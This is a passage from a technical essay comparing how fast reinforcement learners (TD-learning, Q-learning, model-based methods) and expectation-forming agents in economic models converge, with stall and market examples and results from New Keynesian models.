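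*A Lyapunov Theory for Finite-Sample Guarantees of Asynchronous Q-Learning and TD-Learning Variants* (2021) reports that an intermediate look-ahead usually beats both extremes in experiments, and it derives error bounds as explicit functions of n and λ. Duan and Wainwright tested look-aheads of 1, 5 and 10 steps with least-squares TD. The choice made little difference when the state mixed quickly or the method could represent the true values. When the state mixed slowly and the fit was poor, the longer look-aheads reduced the error substantially.

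Their theory suggests looking ahead by about the smaller of the effective horizon and a measure of the mixing time. If γ is 0.99 but the state is nearly independent of its value ten periods earlier, looking ahead around ten periods should be enough. *MINT* notes that the rule requires knowing how the state mixes, and that the guarantee covers only data from the policy being evaluated.

A longer look-ahead does not improve every poor fit. It does not help the stallholder who has a single estimate for both kinds of day, because that estimate depends only on average takings, whatever the look-ahead.

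### One large constant

When γ is close to 1, nearly all of a state's value is a constant that every state shares. Devraj and Meyn write the value as the average reward per period divided by 1 − γ, plus a remainder that stays bounded as γ approaches 1. In the stall's base case, average takings are 2 and the remainder is −1 for a slow day and +1 for a busy one.

| Discount factor | Values of slow and busy days | Asymptotic variance of their average | Asymptotic variance of their difference |
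|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19 and 21 | 81 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 199 and 201 | 9,801 | 3.9 |
| 0.999 | 1,999 and 2,001 | 998,001 | 4.0 |

These variances are for least-squares TD, which has no starting error, so they are large only because of noise. Only the variance of the average becomes very large, and rankings do not depend on it.

Relative TD learning and relative Q-learning subtract δ times a baseline from every target so that they don't have to estimate the large constant. The baseline is a weighted average of the learner's own estimates. If the stallholder sets δ = 1 and γ = 0.9 and uses the plain average of the two estimates as the baseline, the estimates settle at 0.82 and 2.82. They still differ by 2, but the feedback coefficient for an error shared by both falls from 0.9 to −0.1. The stallholder can recover the original values by adding δ/(1 − γ) times the baseline, here 18.18, but this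 multiplies any error in the baseline by ten, which makes the recovered values noisy again.

For relative Q-learning with a separate estimate for each action in each state, Devraj and Meyn show that the asymptotic covariance grows like 1/(1 − ργ)² instead of 1/(1 − γ)². Here ρ is the largest real part among the eigenvalues of the transition matrix under the best policy, leaving out the eigenvalue of 1 that every such matrix has. 1 − ρ is a kind of spectral gap, which is large when the influence of past states fades quickly. With γ = 0.999 and ρ = 0.9, the factor drops from a million to about 98. With ρ = 0.999, it drops only to about 250,000. In the six-node problem from earlier, raising γ from 0.999 to 0.9999 did not slow relative Q-learning.

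The proof covers the asymptotic covariance, and a matching bound for finite runs remains a conjecture. The best step size also depends on ρ, which the learner usually does not know. With the ordinary step size of one over the number of visits, relative Q-learning still converges slowly when ργ exceeds one half.

Devraj and Meyn also proved that ordinary and relative Q-learning have the same asymptotic covariance for differences between estimates if they use the same step sizes. Subtracting the baseline therefore does not, by itself, make the ranking of actions more accurate in the long run. Much of the practical benefit comes from choosing step sizes to suit the differences instead of the overall level of the estimates. An ordinary Q-learner could use those step sizes too, if nobody needed its estimates of the level.

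Sakha and colleagues proved in 2026 that relative TD learning with features can diverge for γ near 1 if the baseline gives weight to states and actions that the learner never visits. If the baseline instead weights states and actions by how often they occur, which the learner can estimate as it goes, the average path is stable for every γ below 1 and every non-negative δ. Both the asymptotic covariance and the bias from correlated data then stay bounded as γ approaches 1.

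These results apply to a fixed policy and data from that policy, and Sakha and colleagues leave Q-learning to future work. The guarantee also assumes that no weighted sum of the features is constant across states, which rules out a separate estimate for every state. Under that assumption, the baseline can change the estimated differences between states as well as the overall level of the estimates. Suppose the stallholder's only feature is 1 on busy days and 0 on slow ones, so its weight is the estimated difference in value between them. The true difference is 2, but ordinary TD learning settles at 5.45 and relative TD learning with δ = 1 settles at 2.86.

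Kobeissi and Berthier propose a variant that gets this example right. It draws pairs of independent observations and learns only from the difference between them, so anything common to all states cancels. Their bound for ordinary TD learning then holds with γ replaced by (1 − g)γ, where g is the spectral gap of the state's transitions, and it stays finite even at γ = 1. If the data do not come as independent samples, the method needs two independent trajectories, and the largest permitted step size depends on g. For the persistent stall, g is 0.1, so with γ = 0.99 the leading factor 1/(1 − γ)² falls from 10,000 to about 84. If the days persisted so strongly that g was 0.001, the factor would still be about 8,300.

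## Do model-based learners need less experience than model-free ones?

When the policy is fixed and the learner keeps a separate estimate for every state, least-squares TD and a model-based method give the same values, so they need the same amount of experience. The amounts differ when the learner also has to choose actions. Theorists have measured this difference most precisely in a setting where exploration is not a problem.

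### Sampling every state and action

In 1999 Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh compared a version of Q-learning with a model-based learner that counts how often each next state occurs and then plans with those frequencies. Both learners could query a simulator as often as they liked for any state and action, and it returned a randomly drawn next state each time, so no part of the environment went unexplored. The two needed roughly the same number of samples, and far fewer than it would take to estimate every transition probability accurately. The model-based learner can plan well without accurate probabilities because it uses them only to average the values of the next states, and errors in individual probabilities largely cancel in that average.

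Their headline bound had no term for the horizon, which is where the two methods differ. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are S states and A actions, and that the learner must get every Q(s, a) to within ε with high probability. On the hardest problems, every method needs at least the order of

SA / [(1 − γ)³ε²]

samples. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, note that model-based methods match this lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

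The cube comes from the way small errors in a model affect long-run values. Suppose a stall earns 1 every day it is open and closes for good each night with probability 1/300. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is worth about 75. A learner estimates the closing probability from N nights, with a standard deviation of about 0.058/√N. A small error in that probability changes the value by about 5,600 times as much, so the estimated value has a standard deviation of about 323/√N. Reducing this to 1 takes about 104,000 nights. If the effective horizon and the stall's expected life both grow tenfold, it takes about 105 million nights, roughly a thousand times as many.

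Li and colleagues studied plain Q-learning when the learner draws one next state for every state-action pair in each round and updates all its estimates together. With at least two actions and a step size of 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t), on the order of SA/[(1 − γ)⁴ε²] samples are enough. They also constructed a problem with four states and two actions in which Q-learning needs at least on the order of 1/[(1 − γ)⁴ε²] rounds, so no better proof could remove the extra factor of 1/(1 − γ). With only one action, Q-learning becomes TD learning, and the third power of 1/(1 − γ) is enough.

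The figures in the table are for 100 states, 10 actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and an allowed error just below 1, or about 1% of the largest possible value. They leave out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Order of samples | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for every method | SA/[(1 − γ)³ε²] | 10^9 |
| Model-based | SA/[(1 − γ)³ε²] | 10^9 |
| Q-learning, step 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t) | SA/[(1 − γ)⁴ε²] | 10^11 |
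| Q-learning, step t^(−0.8) | SA/[(1 − γ)⁵ε^2.5] | 10^13 |
| Q-learning, step 1/t | 2^(1/(1−γ)) × SA/[(1 − γ)⁴ε²] | 10^41 |

The last two rows use upper bounds from Even-Dar and Mansour, so the true numbers may be smaller. The factor of 100 between the model-based method and well-tuned Q-learning compares growth rates on the hardest problems, and the gap could be much smaller on an easier one. The growth rates also leave out constants, which could shift the gap in either direction. A badly chosen step size can increase the experience a learner needs by far more than the lack of a model does.

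Li and colleagues found the same fourth power for Q-learning along a single trajectory. Chen and colleagues report that model-based methods achieve the best possible sample complexity whether the learner uses a simulator, acts in the environment, or works from a fixed set of past data. They add that a learner can reuse a model for a new task without collecting more data.

### Why taking the maximum costs extra samples

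Q-learning uses the highest estimate for the next state in its target. When the estimates are noisy, the highest one tends to have a positive error, so the target is too high on average even if each estimate is right on average.

Suppose a stallholder can charge either of two prices, and each brings in 1 a day on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so each price is worth 10 in the long run. After trying each price 10,000 times, a model-based stallholder can estimate its average daily takings with a standard deviation of 0.01. The larger of the two estimates is too high by 0.0056 on average, so the stallholder overestimates the long-run value by an average of 0.0056/(1 − γ) = 0.056.

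A Q-learner with step size 10/(10 + t) overestimates the values by about 0.2 after the same number of tries. Its steps are large enough to correct the slow error that both estimates share, but too large for the difference between the estimates. That difference stays noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.032 compared with 0.014 for the model-based stallholder. Taking the maximum turns this noise into an upward error, which builds up because each target is used to update the next estimate. Averaging the estimates at the end doesn't remove the error, because it is already in the targets.

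In the long run, the Q-learner needs about 17 times as many samples as the model-based stallholder to make its overestimate as small. With a discount factor of 0.99, it needs about 200 times as many. The ratio grows in proportion to the effective horizon, the extra factor in the bound.

In this example, the noise is the same at every horizon, so the model-based sample size grows with the square of the horizon and the Q-learner's with the cube. In the hardest problems, most of the noise comes from not knowing what the next state will be worth. For the stall that might close, the variance of tomorrow's value is about 19 with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 188 when the horizon is ten times longer. Because this noise grows in proportion to the horizon, it adds one more power of the horizon to each sample size, giving the third and fourth powers in the table.

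Chen and colleagues explain why only overestimates cause Q-learning's slow convergence. They compare the Q-learner with a hypothetical TD learner that receives the same samples but always follows the best policy. Because the Q-learner takes a maximum, its estimates are never below the TD learner's. Its underestimates are therefore no larger than the TD learner's, which shrink at the faster rate, but its overestimates have no comparable limit.

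The problem is worst when several actions are almost equally good. When one action is clearly better, the maximum eventually picks the same action every time, and Q-learning behaves like TD learning near its solution. Double Q-learning is meant to reduce overestimation by keeping two sets of estimates, one to choose the next action and the other to value it. Li and colleagues say it is unclear whether this provably reduces the number of samples needed.

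### Reducing the noise without a model

Variance-reduced Q-learning, which Martin Wainwright proposed in 2019, does close the gap. It works in stages. At the start of each stage, the learner freezes a copy of its estimates and uses a large batch of samples to calculate the average target that the frozen copy implies. It then updates its current estimates with

target = sampled target from current estimates − sampled target from frozen copy + batch average for frozen copy.

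The two sampled targets use the same randomly drawn next state, so most of their noise cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose there are two equally likely next states. The current estimates value them at 40 and 60, and the frozen copy values them at 41 and 60.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, an ordinary target has a standard deviation of 9.9, while the difference between the two sampled targets has a standard deviation of 0.25. The batch average adds its own error, which has a standard deviation of about 0.1 with 10,000 samples.

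The learner can therefore take large steps without making its estimates noisy, and taking the maximum causes less overestimation. At the end of the stage, the learner freezes a new, more accurate copy. Li and colleagues report that this method needs only on the order of SA/[(1 − γ)³ε²] samples for errors below 1, which matches the lower bound.

So a learner can get the sample efficiency of a model without storing one. With 100 states and 10 actions, a full model contains 100,000 transition probabilities, while variance-reduced Q-learning stores a few tables of 1,000 numbers. Chen and colleagues define model-free methods by this lower memory use. They consider it an open question whether such methods can be optimal for every sample size, including very small ones, while still using less memory than a full model.

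### Continuous control and deep networks

A model helps more when the learner knows something about its form. In 2019 Stephen Tu and Benjamin Recht studied linear-quadratic control, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus noise, and costs are quadratic. To evaluate a fixed policy, a learner that fitted the linear model by regression needed fewer samples in the long run than least-squares TD. The number of samples could differ by a factor at least as large as the number of state variables.

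The model-based method needs fewer samples here because each transition provides more equations relative to the number of unknowns. With 10 state variables and a fixed policy, the linear model has 100 coefficients, and each transition provides 10 new equations, one for each variable. Without noise, ten transitions can therefore be enough to determine the model. The value function has 55 quadratic coefficients, but each transition provides only one equation for them. A table of transition probabilities lacks this linear structure. For choosing actions, Tu and Recht also found that the model-based method needed fewer samples on a family of simple examples than policy gradients, which adjust a policy directly from observed costs.

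Deep learning has no equally clean comparison. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Danijar Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer, an agent that learns a neural-network model of its environment and trains inside it. On 30 tasks in three-dimensional environments, Dreamer did better after 100 million frames than two model-free agents, IMPALA and R2D2+, did after a billion. The researchers noted that the model-free agents were not designed to use data efficiently. The agents also differed in much more than whether they had a model, so the tenfold difference in experience can't be attributed to the model alone.

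Model-based learners do not always need less experience than model-free ones. In 2019 Hado van Hasselt, Matteo Hessel and John Aslanides showed that a model-free agent could learn Atari games from less data than a published model-based agent if it replayed its stored experience more often. Replaying stored transitions gives an agent some of the benefit of a model, since it can learn from the same transition many times.

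The sample-size bounds earlier in this section do not apply to any of these agents. They assume a finite table with a separate entry for each state and action, whereas changing one weight in a deep network changes the estimates for many states at once.

### Are both kinds of learner equally slow?

Moll extends his warning about slow learning to both model-free and model-based reinforcement learning. He reasons that reinforcement learning and least-squares learning are both forms of stochastic approximation, so the concern "applies equally to both". But stochastic approximation can be fast or slow, depending on the feedback and the step size.

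In this example, a share pays a dividend of 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Buyers pay the current dividend plus 0.9 times the price they expect next period, so the equilibrium price is 10 on average. The table compares four ways of learning this average price, with all estimates starting at 0.

| Method | Feedback coefficient | Typical error after 10,000 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Average the dividends and divide by 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
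| TD learning, step 1/t | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| TD learning, step 10/t | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Average past prices, when all buyers do the same | 0.9 | 3.8 |

Dividends don't depend on anyone's beliefs, so a least-squares learner who studies them has b = 0, while a TD learner has b = γ. In this fixed environment, Moll's statement is wrong for the ordinary step size. It is closer to the truth for a TD learner with well-chosen steps, which ends up as accurate as the model-based learner. Both then face the same noise, which a long horizon magnifies.

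The last row is the one that matters for Moll's argument, which is about how people forecast prices. Averaging past prices is least-squares learning, yet it gives the same error as the TD learner with step size 1/t. The buyers have a model, but averaging prices to estimate it amounts to bootstrapping, because each day's price includes 0.9 times their own forecast.

Buyers could avoid this by learning about dividends and working out the price from them, but only if they all did so and knew how dividends determine prices. A single buyer who did this while the rest averaged past prices would know what the share ought to be worth but would still forecast next period's price badly.

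An agent can also face both sources of slowness at once. Suppose a stall's takings equal the market price of what it sells, and that price responds to producers' forecasts with coefficient b. A TD learner estimating the stall's value has two components of error, one with coefficient b and the other with coefficient γ, and the larger coefficient determines how fast it eventually learns. A model-based stallholder who averages the takings and divides by 1 − γ has only the error with coefficient b. With b = 0.6 and γ = 0.9, the model-based error shrinks like t^(−0.4) and the TD error like t^(−0.1). With b = 0.95 and the same γ, both shrink like t^(−0.05). A model therefore speeds up learning only if the feedback from the economy is weaker than the feedback from bootstrapping.

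### When the model is wrong

A model-based learner can also converge quickly to the wrong answer. In the persistent stall from the previous section, 95% of days are followed by a day of the same kind, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the true values are 14.7 for slow days and 25.3 for busy ones. A stallholder whose model treats each day as independent of the last correctly learns that half of all days are busy, but calculates values of 19 and 21. Both are wrong by 4.3, and more data will not reduce the error.

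A TD learner with a separate estimate for each kind of day makes no assumption about how the days follow one another, so it eventually gets both values right. How long it takes to become more accurate than the wrong model depends on its step size. If it starts at 0, it needs nearly three million rounds with step size 1/t, but no more than a hundred with step size 10/(10 + t).

Wrong models are harder to detect when the learner's own actions determine what it observes. Suppose a seller with no costs faces demand of 10 − price. The best price is 5, which earns 25. The seller wrongly believes that demand is A − 2 × price and estimates A from sales. At a price of p it sells 10 − p units, so it infers that A is 10 + p. It then charges A/4, the best price under its model. The process settles at A = 13.3 and a price of 3.33. At that price the seller sells the 6.67 units it expects to, so its sales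 don't reveal the error, but it earns only 22.2.

This is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. *Equilibrium World Models* (2026) explains the term as a situation in which the agent's beliefs are the best that a possibly wrong model allows, and the data generated by the agent's own actions confirm them. Learning is fast in this example because b is only 0.25. Raising A by 1 raises the price by 0.25 and the value of A in the data by the same amount. The seller never finds the mistake because sales at a single price contain no information about the slope of demand. A model-free seller who tried several prices and recorded the average profit from each would discover that 5 is better.

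Moll expects wrong models to be common in an economy where households differ widely. Future interest rates in such an economy depend on the whole distribution of wealth, and any forecasting model simple enough for people to use leaves out most of that distribution. People who learn with such a model cannot reach the rational expectations equilibrium, however long they learn. They may instead reach a restricted perceptions equilibrium, where their forecasts fit the data as well as their simple model allows. The t^(b−1) law can describe only how fast they approach that restricted equilibrium.

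### Knowing one's own circumstances and learning only prices

Most households know their own budget much better than they know how interest rates move. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) based a method on this difference in *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics*. The households in their model know their preferences, their budget constraint and the probabilities that govern their own income, but not how prices move. They decide how much to spend based on their own wealth and income, the current price and, where it affects them directly, the current economy-wide shock.

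The computer starts with a guess at this decision rule and simulates hundreds of histories of the whole economy, finding the price that clears the market in each period. For every combination of wealth and income, it calculates expected lifetime utility along each simulated path of prices. It uses the known probabilities for the household's own income, so random draws affect only prices and economy-wide shocks. It then adjusts the decision rule in the direction that raises average utility, holding the price paths fixed because no single household can influence them. The new rule produces new prices, and the process repeats until the rule barely changes.

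The method is model-based for the household's own affairs and model-free for prices. It adds up utility along each simulated path instead of bootstrapping, so the discount factor does not act as a feedback coefficient. Prices still create feedback, because every change in the decision rule changes prices in the next round of simulations.

Yang and colleagues tested three standard models. In the Krusell–Smith model, households save by owning productive capital. In the Huggett model, they lend to one another, and the interest rate has to balance lending and borrowing. The HANK model adds firms that find it costly to change their prices. The table gives averages over ten runs on a single graphics processor. An epoch is one round of simulation and adjustment.

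| Model | Epochs | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Krusell–Smith | 438 | 57 |
| Huggett | 481 | 75 |
| HANK | 497 | 200 |
| Huggett with interest rates given from outside | 289 | 39 |

In the two Huggett rows, the method needs about two thirds more epochs when households' saving affects interest rates, which gives a rough idea of how much feedback slows learning. This slowdown is modest compared with those in the feedback examples above, partly because the algorithm, unlike a learner with step size 1/t, does not average over all its earlier rounds.

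The stopping rule measures only how much the decision rule changes, so comparisons with other methods are better evidence that the results are accurate. When interest rates are set outside the model, the decision rules are almost the same as those from conventional dynamic programming. In the Krusell–Smith model, the paths of total consumption and capital are nearly identical to those from a deep-learning method designed to achieve full rational expectations. In the Huggett model, letting households remember the previous interest rate hardly changed their decisions, so ignoring past prices seems to do little harm there. Yang and colleagues have not yet tested the method on financial crises, where simple forecasts might do worse.

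The run times measure computation, not the amount of experience simulated. At 512 histories per epoch, a typical figure in the experiments, solving the Huggett model takes about 246,000 simulated histories of an entire economy. When Yang and colleagues used only 24 histories per epoch in the Krusell–Smith model, the solutions for how wealthy households should behave varied much more between runs, because few simulated households became that wealthy. They say they do not regard the method as a realistic account of how people learn. The method can find an equilibrium in a minute or two, but this is not evidence that households living through a single history would find it.

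*Equilibrium World Models* keeps rational expectations as the goal and enforces them even in situations that the simulated economy does not reach. Structural reinforcement learning, by contrast, fits households' decisions only to prices that occur in the simulations. Rawat emphasises the resulting advantage that households never need to track the distribution of wealth.

*Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games* (Wibault, Forkel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for mean field games, which are models of populations so large that each agent responds to the distribution of the others rather than to any individual. The method gives agents a memory by using a recurrent neural network to summarise the history of public information, such as past prices. Everyone sees the same public history, so the network needs to process it only once per period,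 however many kinds of agent there are. Remembering each agent's private history as well would make the number of cases grow exponentially.

Memory changed how the agents behaved. In one test, agents want to be near a beach bar while it is open but are penalized for being next to it if it closes, which may happen halfway through. Only agents with memory moved away just before the possible closing time. In a version of the Krusell–Smith model that ended after 128 periods, agents with memory spent their wealth as the end approached, which pushed wages down and interest rates up. Agents without memory did not anticipate the end, although by the researchers' measure they had almost as little to gain from changing their behaviour as agents with memory did.

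Both structural methods converged about ten times faster, in computing time, than the model-free methods in the comparison. Wibault and colleagues considered it meaningless to compare numbers of steps, because the structural methods update every possible household state at once while the model-free methods follow sampled individuals. The result therefore shows that knowing one's own circumstances saves a lot of computation, but not how much experience it saves. Wibault and colleagues have no proof that the method converges to an equilibrium, although it converged stably in all their experiments.

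## How long do beliefs take to reach an equilibrium that they help to create?

People in an economy act on their beliefs, and their actions help produce the data they learn from. How long they take to reach the equilibrium depends on how closely the resulting outcomes match their mistaken beliefs.

### The map from beliefs to outcomes

Economists write β for what people believe about the economy and T(β) for what the economy does when people act on that belief. In the linear market from earlier, β is the price producers expect and T(β) = a + bβ is the price they get on average.

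A belief can also be about a relationship between variables. In the hyperinflation model that Johansson studied, people believe that a one-unit rise in the money supply predicts a rise of θ in next period's price level. When they act on this belief, the true coefficient is T(θ) = ρ(1 + λθ), where ρ is the persistence of the money supply and λ is the weight of expectations in the price. With λ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, if people think that money has no effect on prices (θ = 0), the true coefficient is 0.5. If they come to believe 0.5, the true coefficient rises to 0.725, and the two are equal only when both reach 0.91.

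A rational expectations equilibrium is a fixed point of this map, a belief for which T(β) = β. The differential equation from earlier sets the rate of change of β equal to T(β) − β. The equilibrium is E-stable, a term from the economist George Evans's 1985 work, if beliefs that start close to it return to it under this equation. This holds when every eigenvalue of the derivative of T with respect to β at the equilibrium has a real part below 1, which in the linear market means b < 1. E-stability is a yes-or-no property, so markets with b = 0.95 and b = −0.95 are both simply E-stable.

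### Two markets with the same starting error

Kirchkamp, in *Discussion of “Price Stability and Volatility in Markets with Positive and Negative Expectations Feedback”*, writes out the pricing rules of two markets that economists built for a laboratory experiment. Leaving out small random shocks, they are

price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast)

price = (20/21) × (3 + average forecast).

With negative feedback, the market works like Muth's, and the feedback coefficient b is −20/21. With positive feedback, it works like an asset market, and b is 20/21. The equilibrium price is 60 in both cases.

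Suppose everyone starts by expecting a price of 50, treats that guess as one observation, and then forecasts with the average of the guess and all past prices.

| Prices seen | Forecast with negative feedback | Forecast with positive feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| 1 | 59.76 | 50.24 |
| 2 | 59.92 | 50.39 |
| 10 | 60.00 | 50.92 |
| 50 | 60.00 | 51.55 |
| 10,000 | 60.00 | 53.42 |

With negative feedback, the first price is 69.5, about as far above equilibrium as the forecast was below it. Producers learn at once that they were badly wrong, and averaging the price with their forecast almost cancels the error. With positive feedback, the first price is 50.5, which nearly matches the buyers' forecast, so they see little error to correct. They need about 16 billion prices to close two thirds of the gap between their forecast and equilibrium.

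Averaging is a very good rule for the negative market but the wrong one for the positive market. If everyone instead expected the last price to recur, forecasts in both markets would be within 0.9 of equilibrium after 50 prices. Compared with averaging, the positive market would get there far faster and the negative market more slowly, with its forecasts alternating above and below 60.

### The proposition in "Slow Learning"

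Christiano and colleagues set out to measure where standard models of the whole economy fall between these extremes. They study the general update rule, where the target is the outcome that beliefs produce. They assume that equilibrium beliefs reproduce themselves whatever the step size, that the map from beliefs to outcomes is smooth near the equilibrium, and that b is below 1. The step size must lie between 0 and 1 and behave like 1/t in the long run. A technical condition rules out updates that happen to eliminate an error in some direction.

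Under these assumptions, the error shrinks at least as fast as t^(−(1−b)), the rate described earlier, apart from slowly changing factors. The proposition also implies that convergence is no faster than this for uncountably many starting beliefs near the equilibrium. For these beliefs, the error divided by t^(−(1−b)−δ) grows without bound for any small positive number δ.

The proposition applies only in the long run and only to beliefs that start near the equilibrium. The earlier two-thirds formula, 3^(1/(1−b)), relies on the stronger assumption that the error is proportional to t^(−(1−b)) from the start, so Christiano and colleagues check it against simulations.

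### Results for models of the whole economy

The simple model is New Keynesian, the type that central banks commonly use to study inflation. Each quarter, a firm has only a 15% chance of being able to change its price, and a union has the same chance of being able to change its members' wage. The central bank raises its interest rate by 1.5 percentage points for each extra point of inflation and by 0.25 points when output is 1% above normal. People forecast consumption, inflation and the real wage.

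The medium-sized model comes from a 2005 paper by Christiano, Eichenbaum and Charles Evans. It adds investment, habits in consumption and a central bank that changes interest rates gradually. The last two columns show how many quarters it takes to close two thirds of the starting gap.

| Model | b | Formula | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, sticky prices and wages | 0.84 | 881 | 2,343 |
| Simple, flexible wages | 0.26 | 5 | 6 |
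| Simple, flexible prices | 0.81 | 373 | 980 |
| Simple, response to inflation of 2.5 | 0.55 | 12 | 24 |
| Simple, response to output of 0.125 | 0.71 | 42 | 101 |
| Medium-sized | 0.89 | 33,100 | 89,800 |
| Medium-sized, flexible wages | 0.64 | 22 | 48 |
| Medium-sized, flexible prices | 0.89 | 15,600 | 42,100 |
| Medium-sized, response to inflation of 2.5 | 0.70 | 41 | 98 |
| Simple, flexible wages, interest rate stuck at zero | 0.92 | 1.7 million | 2.6 million |

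In the simple model with sticky prices and wages, beliefs take 220 years to reach equilibrium by the formula and nearly 600 by simulation. For the medium-sized model, the paper's text gives roughly 800 years, but its table implies about 8,300 years by the formula and 22,000 by simulation.

These waits are only rough forecasts. Two versions of the medium-sized model both have b = 0.89 after rounding, yet one takes twice as long as the other because the unrounded values are about 0.886 and 0.894. No economist can measure the feedback in a real economy to the third decimal place. The table still supports a division between economies where beliefs adjust within a few years and economies where they hardly adjust within a lifetime. Wage stickiness and the central bank's behaviour largely determine which group a model belongs to.

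### Why sticky wages make inflation beliefs come true

In the simple model, the pattern of error that takes longest to fade is one in which people both overestimate future inflation and underestimate future consumption.

When wages are flexible, households that expect to be poorer and consume less offer to work more, so wages fall at once and firms' costs fall with them. Firms that expect inflation still raise prices early, in case they can't change them later, but the lower costs offset much of the increase. Inflation is therefore well below what people expected, and they revise their beliefs substantially.

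With sticky wages, a union waits almost seven quarters on average for its next chance to change the wage. If it expects high inflation, it asks for a higher wage now so that its members' pay doesn't fall behind prices. This raises firms' costs, so they charge more, and inflation comes out close to what everyone expected. Households' willingness to work more no longer brings wages down quickly.

Monetary policy does little to break the pattern, because the central bank's responses to the two mistakes leave the real interest rate (the nominal rate minus expected inflation) almost unchanged. In the slowest pattern, expected consumption is 0.92 too low for every 0.38 that expected inflation is too high. If these beliefs came true in full, the bank would raise its rate by 1.5 × 0.38 = 0.57 because of inflation. Consumption makes up four fifths of output, so the bank would also cut the rate by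 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.18 because of weak output. The net rise of 0.39 would barely exceed the extra inflation, so saving would become hardly more attractive and households would have little reason to revise their spending.

This explains why a stronger response to inflation speeds up learning and a stronger response to output slows it down. If the bank ignores output, b falls to 0.64 in the simple model and to 0.27 in the medium-sized one. If it raises its rate by only 1.01 points for each point of inflation, b in the simple model rises to 0.97, and the formula gives 1.5 × 10^14 quarters.

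When the interest rate is stuck at zero, the central bank can't respond to low inflation. Firms that expect falling prices cut their own, the real interest rate rises, people spend less, and inflation falls further. In a similar model with flexible wages, b is 0.33 in normal times and 0.92 when the rate is zero. Christiano and colleagues give a period at zero an 80% chance of continuing each quarter, so it lasts five quarters on average, while learning takes over a million. The rate will almost certainly have risen from zero long before people learn the equilibrium there.

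### How much depends on the assumptions

People in these models learn only intercepts, which are the long-run levels of the variables they forecast. They already know how each variable responds to past conditions and to every shock, so they can subtract the effect of the shocks before they update their beliefs. This is why the learning rule contains no shocks even when the economy has them.

People can learn relationships faster than levels. Suppose people in the hyperinflation model also had to learn the average price level. The feedback coefficient would be λ for that level and λρ for the effect of money, or 0.9 and 0.45 in the example above. Focusing on intercepts isolates the slow part of this problem but does not show how much of people's total forecast error comes from it.

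Adding unexplained noise would not help the learners because, as shown earlier, the starting error never becomes negligible relative to the error from noise when b is above one half.

The choice of starting beliefs matters more. For most of the table, Christiano and colleagues start beliefs exactly in the slowest direction. If only half of the error in people's inflation forecast lies in that direction and the rest fades quickly, two thirds of the gap in the simple model closes once the slow half has shrunk by a third. By the formula, this takes about 12 quarters instead of 881. Closing two thirds of what remains takes until about quarter 10,800. Depending on where beliefs start, they can therefore appear to converge quickly for three years and then almost stop, even in the same economy. This objection applies less to the zero-rate case, where people start by expecting the consumption and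 inflation they knew before the shock, and these beliefs happen to lie close to the slowest direction.

Christiano and colleagues use steps that shrink like 1/t because someone using Bayes' rule would learn about a number that never changes in this way. With a constant step of 0.02, closing two thirds of the gap would take about 340 quarters (85 years) in the simple model and 520 quarters (130 years) in the medium-sized one. Those are still long waits, but a wait of 22,000 years depends on people giving ever less weight to new evidence.

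Convergence this slow also depends on people overlooking a pattern in their own mistakes. Without noise, forecasts along the slowest path all miss in the same direction for thousands of quarters. The people in the model attribute these misses to random shocks, which they wrongly believe are independent. In real data, noise would make the pattern harder to see. With b = 0.84, a belief that is wrong by one point produces an average miss of only 0.16 points. If quarterly noise has a standard deviation of one point, the average miss reaches two standard errors after about 150 quarters, or nearly 40 years. Real forecasters could therefore plausibly overlook the pattern for decades, but not for millennia.

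The paper's robustness checks vary the model more than the learning rule. In the medium-sized model, removing habits, investment costs or gradual interest-rate changes leaves b between 0.88 and 0.90. Another check replaces the random chance to change prices with a cost of changing them. Under rational expectations, the two assumptions are equivalent to a first approximation. Under learning, b stays at 0.84 in the simple model and rises from 0.89 to 0.93 in the medium-sized one. The paper treats these values as very similar, but under the formula, the rise from 0.89 to 0.93 increases the convergence time from 33,100 quarters to several million.

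Christiano and colleagues also solved the zero-rate case without linear approximations. Consumption and inflation stayed far from their equilibrium values throughout the 20 quarters shown. In most of the paper, people in the model make each decision as if they would never change their beliefs again. When the researchers let them take their own future learning into account, consumption and inflation fell somewhat more at first, but convergence remained slow.

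How people turn beliefs into decisions matters far more. In the main models, households forecast their income and interest rates over their whole future and choose how much to spend. Many earlier papers use Euler-equation learning, in which people look only one period ahead and base today's consumption directly on their forecast of tomorrow's. In the model with sticky prices and flexible wages, switching to Euler-equation learning raises b from 0.26 to 0.95 and the time given by the formula from 5 quarters to 1.6 billion. The equations for this comparison leave out the central bank's response to output. Including it lowers b to about 0.87, which still means thousands of quarters. Flexible wages are therefore enough for fast learning only if people plan far ahead.

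### Would anyone choose to learn faster?

Scaling up the steps by 1/(1 − b) would make up for the feedback, as it does for a value learner with a long horizon. If everyone used steps of g/(g + t) with g = 1/(1 − b), two thirds of the gap would close in about 12 quarters in the simple model and 19 in the medium-sized one.

A single forecaster in a large market can't bring this about, because the price doesn't respond to one person's forecast and that person's feedback coefficient is therefore zero. Someone who believes prices vary around a fixed average should weight all past prices equally, which means using a step size of 1/t. The learners that Marcet and Sargent describe hold this belief. They may give recent observations extra weight, but the extra weight has to fade, so it doesn't change their long-run speed of convergence.

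However, the belief is wrong, and a forecaster can profit from the error. The share from the previous section costs its current dividend plus 0.9 times the price buyers expect next period. Its equilibrium price is 10, and buyers start by expecting 0. After 100 periods of averaging past prices, they expect 4.1 on average, but the next price averages 4.7.

A lone forecaster who has worked out the equilibrium and predicts 10 is wrong by more than 5. One who averages prices like everyone else misses the expected price by about 0.6. One who uses steps of about 10/t, and so gives recent prices more weight, misses by about 0.2, because recent prices reflect how far the market has risen.

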